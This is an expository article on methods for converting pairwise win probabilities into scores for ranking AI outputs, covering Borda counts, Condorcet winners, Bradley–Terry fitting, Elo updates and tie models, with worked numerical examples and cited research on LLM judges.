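# Turning pairwise win probabilities into scores for ranking AI outputs and actions

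## Win probabilities and the scores made from them

In pairwise comparison, a judge, which may be a person or a machine, looks at two candidates at a time and reports which is better. Psychologists, food technologists and chess tournament organisers used this method long before anyone applied it to computers, and much of the training and testing of large language models now relies on it. The win probability p(i,j) is the probability that the judge prefers candidate i to candidate j, so a value of 0.7 means that i would win about seven comparisons in ten. People who have these probabilities for a whole set of candidates usually want a single score for each one. There are several reasonable ways to calculate the scores, and they can disagree about which candidate is best.

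### Why judges compare pairs

Asking a language model to grade a text from 0 to 100 is easier than comparing texts in pairs, but it isn't clear that an 85 on one question means the same as an 85 on another. Researchers call this kind of grading pointwise judging. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes it from pairwise judging, in which the model only chooses the better of two texts. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recommended pairs for experiments in which "no natural measuring scale is available". He worked on taste tests, where people find it easier to deal with a few samples at a time and the palate tires. Chatbot answers pose a similar problem, since helpfulness has no natural scale.

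*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) shows how a judge's grades can go wrong. It compares the grades that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, gave to 480 chatbot answers with those of a stronger model, GPT-5, which it treats as the truth. GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the answers, and its grades correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.39. Yet when it graded two answers differently, it gave the better one the higher grade 73.6% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the judge's accuracy because it leaves out ties; an agreement index that allows for them is 0.641. These results are a reason to trust the order of a judge's grades more than their size. But Sood derived the comparisons by subtracting one grade from another, so they don't test what happens when someone asks a judge to compare two answers directly.

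*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compares the reliability of pointwise grading and pairwise judging. Pointwise grading had a reliability ceiling between 0.600 and 0.798, depending on the set-up, which adding test questions could not raise. For pairwise judging, even the lower bounds on the ceiling were higher, at 0.934 and 0.824. This advantage depends on balancing which answer the judge sees first.

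Other results are less favourable to pairwise comparison. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of scientific papers, and found that comparing papers beat rating them, but that the advantage disappeared after correcting for where each method placed its scores on the scale. The ratings were too high or too low overall, but comparing did not order the papers any better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges forced to choose between two answers often reversed their choice when asked again, even when their own grades for the two were nearly equal. I take this mostly as a warning against relying on a single verdict. If two answers are equally good, the right win probability is one half, and averaging the repeated verdicts of a judge that keeps switching will give roughly that.

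A win probability also doesn't measure whether either candidate is good, however good the judge is. If every candidate answer is dangerous, the one with the highest win rate is still dangerous, so Sood warns against relying on win rates alone for absolute safety thresholds.

### What the candidates are and where the probabilities come from

In AI work, a candidate is most often one answer to a prompt. It can also be a reasoning trace (the steps a model writes down on the way to an answer), an action, or a stretch of behaviour. For example, Sood notes that Christiano and colleagues, in 2017, learned from human comparisons between segments of trajectories, which are records of what a system did over time. When the candidates are whole models, p(i,j) is the chance, averaged over prompts, that model i beats model j, with a tie counting as half a win.

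A model's average win rate depends on the random draws used to generate the outputs, as well as on the models being compared. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) ranked models by their average win rates under a GPT-4o judge, once with each model sampling its words independently and once with all of them using the same random draws. Sharing the draws produced more ties, generally lower win rates and a different ranking.

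Vote shares are the oldest source of win probabilities. Bradley reports a taste test of four versions of a product in which version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, a share of 0.80. Versions 3 and 4 were never compared, so that pair has no vote share. Small leads take many votes to establish. Even with 400 comparisons, a true win probability of 0.55 is only about two standard errors from 0.5.

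A preference model fills such gaps by learning to predict the choice. It takes two candidates, usually with the prompt, and returns a win probability. In *Preference learning made easy* (2025), the researchers trained a small language model to complete the sentence "The better answer is Candidate Response" with either A or B. They trained it on every pair in both orders, and at test time they ran it in both orders and averaged the results. To simulate more opinionated judges, they then divided the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by 0.2, which turns a probability of 0.60 into about 0.88. A win matrix can therefore look decisive partly because of a setting the researchers chose.

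Many developers skip this training and prompt a general-purpose language model to act as judge. Before a language model writes a word it assigns a raw score, a logit, to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *SCOPE* (2026) takes the logits for "A" and "B" at the first token of the reply, ignores all the others, and converts the two into probabilities that sum to one:

p(A beats B) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B))

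Logits of 2.0 and 0.6 give a win probability of 0.80. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists two alternatives: asking the judge for a numerical preference, or repeating the question and averaging the choices.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) estimated win probabilities from a judge's repeated choices instead of its token probabilities, because a chat model's token probabilities may not stay calibrated after its later training. An answer to which the model gives 80% may not win 80% of the time. However, the judge made only four choices per prompt, which is too few to distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one. It was unanimous on 73% to 79% of prompts, and the method capped the probability for a unanimous result at 0.9.

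### What a score is for

People use scores for different purposes. Sometimes they only need to pick one candidate. In best-of-N, for instance, a developer draws N answers from a model and returns the one that a selection rule ranks first, so the order of the other answers doesn't matter. A leaderboard has to order all the candidates, so swapping eighth and ninth place counts as a mistake.

When scores are used to train a policy, the sizes of the gaps between them matter as well as their order. A policy is the rule, here usually a language model, that gives each possible output or action a probability. Training shifts those probabilities towards outputs with higher scores. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same ranking as 100, 2 and 1, but they can change the policy in very different ways.

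A candidate's score often comes from a reward model, which takes one candidate and returns one number, and which developers usually train on pairwise choices. Any reward model yields a preference model, since passing the difference between two rewards through a logistic curve gives a win probability. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that preference models built this way are only a special case. In general, a preference model's win probabilities need not be consistent with a fixed score for each candidate.

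### Four candidates and two plausible winners

Suppose a judge has compared four answers, A, B, C and D. The win matrix is the table of all their pairwise win probabilities. Each entry is the probability that the answer in the row beats the answer in the column, and the two entries for any pair sum to one.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.80 | 0.90 |
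| C | 0.45 | 0.20 | – | 0.60 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – |

The table supports choosing either A or B, depending on the criterion for winning. A narrowly beats every other answer, so it wins if the winner must beat every rival. B loses narrowly to A but beats the other two by wide margins, so it wins if the goal is to do best against a randomly drawn rival. These numbers could come from 100 raters, of whom 55 rank A first and 45 rank it last, with B usually the favourite among the other three answers.

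The disagreement goes back to eighteenth-century France. In *On elections by ballot*, presented in 1770 and published in 1784, Borda gave candidates points for their rank on each ballot and showed that this amounts to adding up their votes over all two-way contests, a sum that favours B here. In 1785 Condorcet used the votes only to decide who won each contest (Barnett, 2020, *The French Connection*), which makes A the winner. Condorcet also found that majority preferences can form a cycle: among his 60 voters, P beat Q by 33 to 27, Q beat R by 42 to 18, and R beat P by 35 to 25. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that the same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He used the share of judgments favouring each item to estimate how far apart the items lie on a scale. Two years later the mathematician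 Ernst Zermelo studied how to rank chess players. Counting wins works in a round robin, where every pair meets equally often, but Zermelo's *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* observed that it "fails completely" when a tournament breaks off early. He estimated a strength for each player instead. Statisticians overlooked his paper until the mid-1960s, according to *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (David and Edwards, 2001). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952 and tried it on two tasters' opinions of roast pork from pigs on different diets.

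### Cycles, and what one number cannot hold

In an uneven version of Condorcet's cycle, candidate X beats Y with probability 0.9, Y beats Z with probability 0.6, and Z beats X with probability 0.6.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.10 | – | 0.60 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |

Condorcet's voters each had a consistent ranking, and the cycle appeared only in the totals. A single group of such voters could not produce the X, Y, Z table. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "X over Y", "Y over Z" and "Z over X", so the three shares could sum to at most 2, but here they sum to 2.1. Some of the inconsistency must have another source. Perhaps different people judged different pairs, or a judge attended to different qualities in different pairs.

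Two conditions describe how orderly a win matrix is. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, in the same case, i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k.

The X, Y, Z matrix fails even the weak condition, because X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, yet X beats Z only 40% of the time. The four-candidate matrix passes the weak condition, with the order A, B, C, D, but fails the strong one. A beats B with probability 0.55 and B beats C with probability 0.80, so the strong condition requires A to beat C with probability at least 0.80, but the actual probability is 0.55. The strong condition does hold among B, C and D, since B beats D with probability 0.90, which exceeds both the 0.80 for B against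 C and the 0.60 for C against D.

Many scoring methods assume that the win probability depends only on the difference between two scores and rises with it. This assumption implies strong transitivity because, if i scores above j and j scores above k, the gap from i to k is the sum of the other two gaps and so at least as large as either. No four scores can reproduce the A, B, C, D matrix exactly under this assumption.

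The Bradley–Terry model, which converts differences between fitted strengths into probabilities through a logistic curve, is stricter still. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, give the exact requirement, which is that for every three candidates

p(i,j) × p(j,k) × p(k,i) = p(i,k) × p(k,j) × p(j,i).

If B beats C by 4 to 1 and C beats D by 1.5 to 1, B must beat D by 6 to 1 for an exact fit, a probability of about 0.86. The table has 0.90, so even this more regular part of the matrix fits only approximately. For X, Y and Z the two products are 0.324 and 0.016, so those three do not fit at all.

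Replacing the table with scores unavoidably loses some information. Bradley counts t(t − 1)/2 free probabilities among t candidates but only t − 1 free strengths, so with four candidates, three numbers replace six. This loss is often acceptable because the strengths smooth out noise and keep the general picture. A cycle is worse because the scores must then get at least one matchup wrong. If the likelier winner must have the higher score, X needs a higher score than Y, Y a higher score than Z, and Z a higher score than X, which is impossible. Equal scores would predict ties that the matrix doesn't contain. Ranking them X, Y, Z contradicts Z's win over X, while ranking them Z, X, Y contradicts Y's win over Z. Both wins have probability 0.6, so their size gives no reason to contradict one rather than the other.

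## The Borda score, or average win probability

The simplest way to turn a win matrix into scores is to average each row. With n candidates, the Borda score of candidate i is its mean win probability against the other n − 1:

Borda(i) = [sum of p(i,j) over every other candidate j] / (n − 1)

The Borda score of i is also the chance that i beats an opponent drawn at random from the rest. In the four-answer example, B scores (0.45 + 0.80 + 0.90)/3, or about 0.717.

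| Answer | Sum of win probabilities | Borda score | Points from 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.65 | 0.550 | 165 |
| B | 2.15 | 0.717 | 215 |
| C | 1.25 | 0.417 | 125 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.317 | 95 |

B comes first by a wide margin, even though the judge prefers A to B 55% of the time. The rule also resolves the cycle, scoring X at 0.65, Z at 0.50 and Y at 0.35. X ranks above Z despite usually losing to it, because X's 0.90 win probability against Y outweighs that narrow loss.

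The table's last column shows where the Borda score gets its name. On each ballot, Borda's rule gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, so with four candidates first place earns 3 points and last place earns none. A gets 3 points from each of the 55 raters who rank it first and none from the 45 who rank it last, for a total of 165. A candidate's points equal the votes it wins across all its two-way contests, so dividing them by 300, the most any answer could get, gives its Borda score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) note in *Distributional Preference Learning* that their average win probability differs from the usual voting definitions only by an affine transformation (multiplying by a constant and adding another). Their average includes a candidate's comparison with itself, counted as one half. This moves B from 0.717 to 0.663 and shrinks every score's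 distance from 0.5 by the same proportion, so the order stays the same.

The match with voting holds when every voter in a single group ranked every candidate and each p(i,j) is the share of that group who ranked i above j. The average can also be computed without such a group, as with the X, Y, Z table, which no set of consistent voters could have produced.

### Averaging over a list or over a model's outputs

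The opponent pool can be a probability distribution over answers instead of a list of candidates. A language model can write an enormous number of different answers to a prompt, so it often makes more sense to average over the answers it tends to write. If the pool gives candidate j probability q(j), the score of i is the sum of q(j) × p(i,j) over the whole pool, where comparing an answer with itself counts as one half.

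Suppose a model writes D 70% of the time and A, B and C 10% of the time each. C's score against this pool is 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.60, or 0.535. Its score against the other three listed answers was 0.417. The win probabilities are the same, but C is now compared with D much more often, and D is the only answer C usually beats.

When the pool is the model's own outputs, their average score is exactly one half, because every comparison between two of them has one winner and one loser. An answer that scores above one half therefore usually beats what the model would otherwise have written. C scores above one half here, although it was below average on the list.

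### Estimating the score

You can estimate a candidate's Borda score without filling in the whole win matrix by comparing the candidate with k opponents drawn at random from the pool and recording the fraction it wins. Each comparison gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and its expected value is the Borda score, so the estimate is unbiased. If the true score is s and the comparisons are independent, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/k), which is at most 0.5/√k.

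With k = 4, the standard error can be as large as 0.25, which is more than the gap of 0.167 between A and B. If A and B each play four random opponents, B gets more wins than A about 56% of the time, the same number about 25%, and fewer about 19%. With k = 100, the standard error is at most 0.05, and B gets more wins about 99% of the time.

The opponents have to be random. If B met only A, its estimated score would settle at 0.45 no matter how many comparisons the judge made.

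Some judges return a probability instead of a verdict, and averaging those probabilities removes part of the noise. For B with four random opponents, the standard error falls from about 0.23 to about 0.10. For A it falls to zero, because A's win probability is 0.55 against every opponent. This assumes that the judge's probabilities are right, and averaging won't correct them if they're wrong.

The number of comparisons needed to tell two candidates apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between their scores, Δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, implies that ln(1/δ)/Δ² comparisons per candidate are enough to keep the chance of misordering two candidates below δ. With δ = 0.05, this is 108 comparisons each for A and B, somewhat more than they need, and about 30,000 each for a gap of 0.01. Ranking many candidates adds a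 logarithmic factor, because all the estimates have to be accurate enough at once. If a thousand candidates share the same 5% chance of error, ln(1000/0.05), about 9.9, replaces ln(1/0.05), about 3.0, so each candidate needs roughly three times as many comparisons.

### Guarantees that need no model of the judge

Much of the research on ranking assumes a parametric model such as Bradley–Terry, in which a fixed formula converts strengths into win probabilities. Counting wins doesn't need this assumption, and several theorems show that it loses little accuracy as a result.

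Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied ranking candidates by total wins when each pair is compared a random number of times. They call this Copeland counting, but it estimates the Borda score because it adds up individual comparisons won. (A Copeland score counts only how many opponents a candidate beats more than half the time.) If each of n candidates is in about m comparisons, counting finds the top k, with a chance of error below 1 in n^14, whenever the scores on either side of the cut-off differ by at least 8√(ln n/m). If the gap may be as small as one seventh of √(ln n/m), any method will fail at least one time in seven on some win matrix. Counting is therefore optimal up to a constant, but the constant is large. For a given gap, the number of comparisons that the theorem proves sufficient is about 3,000 times the number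 it proves necessary. This makes the result more useful for predicting how the required number of comparisons grows than for deciding how many to run.

They also compared counting with Spectral MLE, a method designed for Bradley–Terry data, on simulated sets of 500 candidates. When the data followed a Bradley–Terry model, both methods found the top 125 perfectly. Then the researchers added one candidate that always beat the top quarter and always lost to everyone else, and only counting still found the right set. This comparison somewhat favours counting, since the "right set" was defined as the candidates with the highest Borda scores. The tests on answers from paid online workers are fairer because the questions had factual answers, such as which of two piano keys has the higher frequency. Counting made fewer mistakes there too, although the three datasets had only 8 to 16 candidates each.

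*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that uses the results so far to choose the next comparisons, which avoids unnecessary comparisons for candidates whose position is already clear. In each round, it compares every unresolved candidate with a random opponent, then updates the candidate's fraction of wins and the margin of error around it. Once a candidate is clearly above or below the cut-off, the algorithm assigns it to the corresponding group and stops testing it.

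This scheme needs about 1/gap² comparisons for each candidate, where the gap is the distance from its score to the nearest score on the other side of the cut-off. A fixed schedule gives every candidate as many comparisons as the closest call needs. To find the single best answer in the four-answer example, the adaptive scheme needs 36 comparisons for B, 36 for A, 11 for C and 6 for D, about 89 in total, against 4 × 36 = 144 for the fixed schedule. These numbers leave out constants and logarithms, so they are only useful for comparing the two schedules. The saving grows with the number of candidates, n. When neighbouring scores are about 1/n apart, the total falls from around n³ to around n².

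Heckel and colleagues proved that assuming a parametric model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no win probability is close to 0 or 1. Under such a model, each comparison carries information about other pairs, but any set of Borda scores that some win matrix can produce can also come from a parametric one, so the assumption doesn't rule out the hard cases. The saving can be larger when the better candidate almost always wins, because ranking then becomes ordinary sorting. Sorting methods can find the best of n candidates in about n log n comparisons, while the win-counting algorithm needs about n² log n.

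The assumption can also do harm when it is false. In a simulation with ten candidates, the researchers replaced a growing share of a Bradley–Terry matrix with random numbers. Two algorithms that relied on the matrix's structure came to fail very often, while the win-counting algorithm kept working. The researchers acknowledge that those two algorithms were never designed for such data.

### The Borda winner in dueling bandits

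A bandit problem is one in which a learner repeatedly chooses among candidates whose average payoffs it doesn't know. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two candidates and finds out only which one won. Most early work looked for the Condorcet winner. In *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015), Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues looked instead for the Borda winner, the candidate with the highest Borda score. If a candidate plays random opponents and gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, its average payoff is its Borda score, so any ordinary bandit algorithm can be used to find the Borda winner.

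They proved that this simple approach is close to the best possible. When all win probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, any algorithm that reliably finds the Borda winner needs a number of duels proportional to the sum of 1/gap² over the other candidates, however it picks the pairs. An algorithm can use fewer duels only if the matrix has some helpful structure. For instance, if the leading candidates differ mostly in their results against a few opponents, the algorithm can concentrate on those opponents. An algorithm that does this needed as few as half the duels on two sets of web search data.

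The Borda winner looks easier to find than the Condorcet winner if only the final choice matters. In 2015, the best known guarantees for finding a Condorcet winner required a number of comparisons that grew at least with the square of the number of candidates. For Borda, the guaranteed number grows in proportion to the number of candidates when the leader is ahead by a fixed amount. Borda is harder if every poor choice along the way counts and preferences can shift arbitrarily between rounds. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) measures performance by regret, the total shortfall from always choosing the best candidate. Over T rounds with K candidates, regret grows like √(KT) for the Condorcet goal and at least like K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) for the Borda goal. With ten candidates and a million rounds, those expressions are about 3,200 and 21,500. Regret is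 higher for Borda because the learner has to keep playing against all the opponents, including the bad ones, to learn a Borda score.

### The case for the rule and the case against it

Apart from ties, a Borda winner always exists, but a Condorcet winner may not, and when both exist they can differ. Jamieson and colleagues compared features for ranking documents in two search datasets. One dataset had no Condorcet winner, and in the other the Condorcet winner came second by Borda score.

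The Borda score also takes into account how likely each win is. Jamieson and colleagues imagine a set of T-shirt designs in which one beats each of the others with probability 0.51. A second design loses to it with probability 0.51 but always beats the rest. With ten designs, the first has a Borda score of 0.51 and the second a score of about 0.94. They think the second should clearly win.

Errors in single entries also do less damage. Changing p(i,j) by some amount changes the scores of i and j by that amount divided by n − 1 and doesn't change the others. If a better estimate of A against B moved it from 0.55 to 0.49, A would stop being the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score would fall only from 0.55 to 0.53. A would have to beat B with probability 0.80 to match B's Borda score. However, two candidates with nearly equal Borda scores can swap places after a tiny change.

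The main objection to the Borda rule is that a candidate that beats every other candidate head to head can still lose. Condorcet thought this a flaw, and WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities* illustrates it with five voters and a candidate that beats each rival by 3 to 2 but loses the Borda count. The result in the four-answer example is even harder to defend, because 55 of the 100 raters think A is the best answer and B still wins. B wins because of how well it does against C and D, which are not serious contenders.

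The disagreement can't arise if the win matrix satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, as every Bradley–Terry matrix does, because the Borda order then agrees with the head-to-head order. Without that condition, the Borda count may miss the Condorcet winner, but it never picks a candidate that loses to everyone. A Condorcet winner scores above one half because every number in its row is above one half, and by the same reasoning a candidate that loses to everyone scores below one half. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), the mathematician Donald Saari has shown that no other positional rule (one that awards fixed points for each place on a ballot) always ranks the Condorcet winner above a candidate that loses to everyone.

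Saari argues more generally that most voting paradoxes come from throwing away information. In his example, six people prefer milk to wine to beer, five prefer beer to wine to milk, and four prefer wine to beer to milk. Milk has the most first places, beer beats milk in a runoff, and wine beats each of the others head to head. The Borda count also chooses wine, with 19 points to beer's 14 and milk's 12. This is a good argument against counting only first places, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, since both methods choose wine. To settle it, Borda's defenders have to argue that head-to-head contests also discard important information about how large each win was and how the voters ranked everyone else.

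The strength of that argument depends on where the probabilities come from. If they come from one unsure judge who prefers B to D 90% of the time but A to B only 55% of the time, then B is probably much better than D, while A and B are probably close. Thurstone built his scale on this kind of reasoning, and a rule that uses only the winner of each pair would discard the evidence. If the probabilities are instead shares of people with settled opinions, 0.90 means only that 90% of them prefer B to D. Those people might barely care about the difference, while the 55% who prefer A to B might care a great deal.

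## The Bradley–Terry score, a fitted strength

Counting wins gives a candidate the same credit for beating a strong opponent as for beating a weak one. This is fair when everyone meets the same opponents, but otherwise an easy schedule produces a flattering score. The Bradley–Terry model instead gives each candidate a strength and looks for the strengths that best explain all the results together. Candidate i gets a score s_i, and the model assumes that

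p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

Equal scores give a win probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. If we define the strength of candidate i as π_i = exp(s_i), the formula becomes p(i,j) = π_i/(π_i + π_j), so the ratio π_i/π_j is the odds that i beats j.

Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen ways to derive this formula. In one, each candidate makes an impression on the judge equal to its strength plus random noise, and the judge picks the candidate that made the stronger impression. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. Normally distributed noise gives Thurstone's model. The two models usually fit data almost equally well, so the choice between them matters less than the assumption that a single strength per candidate is enough.

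### Fitting the scores

Let w(i,j) be the number of times i beat j, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The log-likelihood of a set of scores is

ℓ(s) = sum over all ordered pairs (i,j) of w(i,j) × log σ(s_i − s_j)

and the best scores are the ones that make it as large as possible.

In this formula, w(i,j) doesn't have to be a whole number. If a judge returns a probability of 0.8 for i instead of a verdict, the comparison can count as 0.8 of a win for i and 0.2 of a win for j. A probability used this way is called a soft label. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) uses the same loss for any outcome between 0 and 1. A soft label of 0.8 has the same effect on the fitted scores as ten verdicts split 8 to 2, each with a tenth of the usual weight. But it provides less evidence than ten full verdicts, so error bars that treat it as ten verdicts will be too narrow.

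Developers train most reward models with the same formula. As *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes it, they add a layer to a language model so that it returns a single number r for each answer, then minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over a set of human choices. Here a network computes each answer's strength from its text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

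### Predicted wins equal observed wins

The best scores satisfy a simple condition. Take one pair, let d be s_i − s_j, and let n(i,j) be the number of times the judge compared them. The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the derivative of log σ(−d) is −σ(d). Raising s_i slightly therefore changes this pair's part of the log-likelihood at the rate

w(i,j) × (1 − σ(d)) − w(j,i) × σ(d) = w(i,j) − n(i,j) × σ(d)

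At the maximum, these rates must sum to zero over all of i's opponents, so

sum over j of n(i,j) × σ(s_i − s_j) = sum over j of w(i,j)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for i across the comparisons it was in, and the right side is the number it won. Hamilton and colleagues call this equality the retrodictive criterion. They also show that, among win probabilities that satisfy it, the Bradley–Terry ones have the highest entropy, which roughly means that they assume as little as possible beyond the win totals.

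The condition also means that, for a given schedule, the scores depend on the results only through each candidate's total wins. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, reversing all three results changes neither the totals nor the scores, so the model can't detect cycles. For the X, Y, Z matrix, with every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores are 0.42 for X, 0 for Z and −0.42 for Y. The model then predicts that X beats Z and Z beats Y 60% of the time each, when the true figure is 40% for both. It therefore predicts the wrong favorite in two of the three matchups.

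### The zero point, and when no finite fit exists

The model uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions, and the zero point is arbitrary. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets the average of the scores to zero, which makes exp(s_i) the odds that i beats a candidate of average strength. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which ranks language-model agents by their results in games, gives the weakest agent a rating of 0. When new agents join, it anchors the scale to older agents that haven't changed, because otherwise a new weakest agent would shift every rating.

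Like a win rate, a fitted score can't show whether a candidate is good in absolute terms. A reward model's zero point could differ from one prompt to the next, because the training loss only compares answers to the same prompt.

Sometimes no finite scores maximise the likelihood. The obvious case is a candidate that has won every comparison, since raising its score always improves the fit. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a less obvious one. Teams a and b play twice and win once each, c and d do the same, and a beats c in the only other game. Every team has a win and a loss. But raising the scores of a and b by the same amount leaves the predictions for a against b unchanged and makes a's win over c more likely, so the fit keeps improving however far a and b rise above c and d.

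A finite fit exists only if the candidates can't be split into two groups where one never loses to the other. If no comparisons link two groups, the gap between their scores could be anything. When the comparisons link all the candidates, soft labels strictly between 0 and 1 keep the scores finite because both sides of every comparison get part of a win.

With ordinary votes, a small penalty on extreme scores solves the problem. Newman's version gives each candidate two imaginary games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. In the four-team example, the scores become 0.41 for a, 0.21 for b, −0.21 for d and −0.41 for c, and a's predicted chance of beating c falls from 1 to 0.69. The penalty pulls every score towards the average, so strong candidates' predicted wins fall slightly short of their observed wins. This effect shrinks as a candidate's comparisons increase, from large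 at three comparisons to almost none at three thousand.

### Zermelo's iteration

The condition for the best scores has no general solution in closed form, so Zermelo solved it by repetition. Substituting π_i/(π_i + π_j) for the win probability and rearranging gives his update:

π_i ← (total wins of i) / (sum over j of n(i,j)/(π_i + π_j))

1. Give every candidate a starting strength, such as 1.
2. Use the update to calculate a new strength for each candidate from its total wins and the current strengths.
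3. Repeat step 2 until the strengths stop changing.
4. Take logarithms to get the scores, and subtract their average.

In the four-answer example, with one soft-label comparison per pair, the win totals are 1.65 for A, 2.15 for B, 1.25 for C and 0.95 for D. Each answer has three opponents and every strength starts at 1, so the first denominator is 3/2 for all four. Updating the strengths simultaneously gives 1.10, 1.43, 0.83 and 0.63, which are exactly twice the Borda scores. The ratio of B's strength to A's is 1.30 after this first pass, rises to 1.47 after the second and settles at 1.74.

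Zermelo's method is reliable but slow. Newman found that grouping the terms differently gives an update that reaches the same answer much faster:

π_i ← (sum over j of w(i,j) × π_j/(π_i + π_j)) / (sum over j of w(j,i)/(π_i + π_j))

On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, the newer update needed about 12 passes on average, while Zermelo's needed about 1,270. On five real datasets without ties, the newer update was 3.4 to 41 times faster. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* still uses Zermelo's update, now called the minorization–maximization algorithm.

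### Elo ratings and the order of games

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, updates ratings after each game instead of fitting all the games together. If i plays j, the new rating of i is

R_i ← R_i + K × (S − E), where E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is the predicted result, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The prediction uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and one unit of s equals about 174 points.

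Tang and colleagues show that each Elo update is a step of gradient descent, a method that improves a fit through repeated small corrections. The term S − E is the observed result minus the predicted one, and these differences must sum to zero in the full fit. But Elo uses each game for only one correction, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games.

Suppose A and B both start at 1400, K is 32, and they win one game each. If A wins first, it rises to 1416 and B falls to 1384. B's win then counts as a small upset, so B finishes about 3 points ahead; reversing the order of the wins puts A ahead by the same amount. The error can be much larger over a longer run. If A wins 55 games in a row and then loses 45 in a row, it ends more than 400 points behind B, while a Bradley–Terry fit to the same 100 games puts A 35 points ahead.

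That order is deliberately extreme, and shuffled games distort the ratings far less. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where people compare models' answers to questions about scientific literature, warns of the same problem with online Elo ratings. To measure it, *Elo Uncovered* (2023) repeatedly shuffled the results of 1,000 games between two models and recalculated the ratings after each shuffle. Averaging over many shuffles removes most of the dependence on order, but if all the games are available, it's simpler to fit the Bradley–Terry model to them directly.

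A smaller K also reduces the effect of order, though ratings then take longer to move away from their starting values. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, tested several ranking methods on comparisons of language models and found that Elo was the most sensitive to its settings. The best K in their tests was below the commonly used 32. Counting recent games more makes sense for a chess player who is improving, but there is little reason to do so for a language model whose weights don't change, because its strength stays the same.

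### Ties

The simplest way to treat a tie is to count it as half a win for each side, which is the same as a soft label of 0.5. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena has done this. Butler and Whelan note that this method breaks the model's assumption of only two outcomes but can work well if the goal is just to estimate strengths. The method can't predict how often two candidates will tie.

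Two older extensions do predict ties, each with one extra number, ν. In the Rao–Kupper model, the judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below some threshold, which gives i a chance of π_i/(π_i + ν × π_j) of winning. Davidson's model gives ties a weight of their own:

chance that i wins = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν × √(π_i × π_j))

chance of a tie = ν × √(π_i × π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν × √(π_i × π_j))

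The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both make ties most common between equal candidates, but as the gap in strength grows, ties become rare faster in Rao–Kupper. Suppose both models predict ties in a third of games between equals. When one candidate is four times as strong as the other, Rao–Kupper predicts ties in 22% of games and Davidson in 29%. Davidson's condition for the best fit uses wins plus half of ties, as the half-win method does.

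Ameli and colleagues found that, on Chatbot Arena data, both models had errors of more than 10% on ties. Using the same ν for all pairs was too restrictive. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs cut the error by a factor of about 100.

### The four answers fitted

For the four-answer matrix, with every pair compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores are 0.71 for B, 0.16 for A, −0.27 for C and −0.60 for D. On the Elo scale with D at zero, they are 228 for B, 131 for A and 57 for C. The order is the same as the Borda order, but several of the predicted win probabilities are poor.

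| Pair | True win probability of the first answer | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| A against C | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| A against D | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| B against C | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| B against D | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| C against D | 0.60 | 0.58 |

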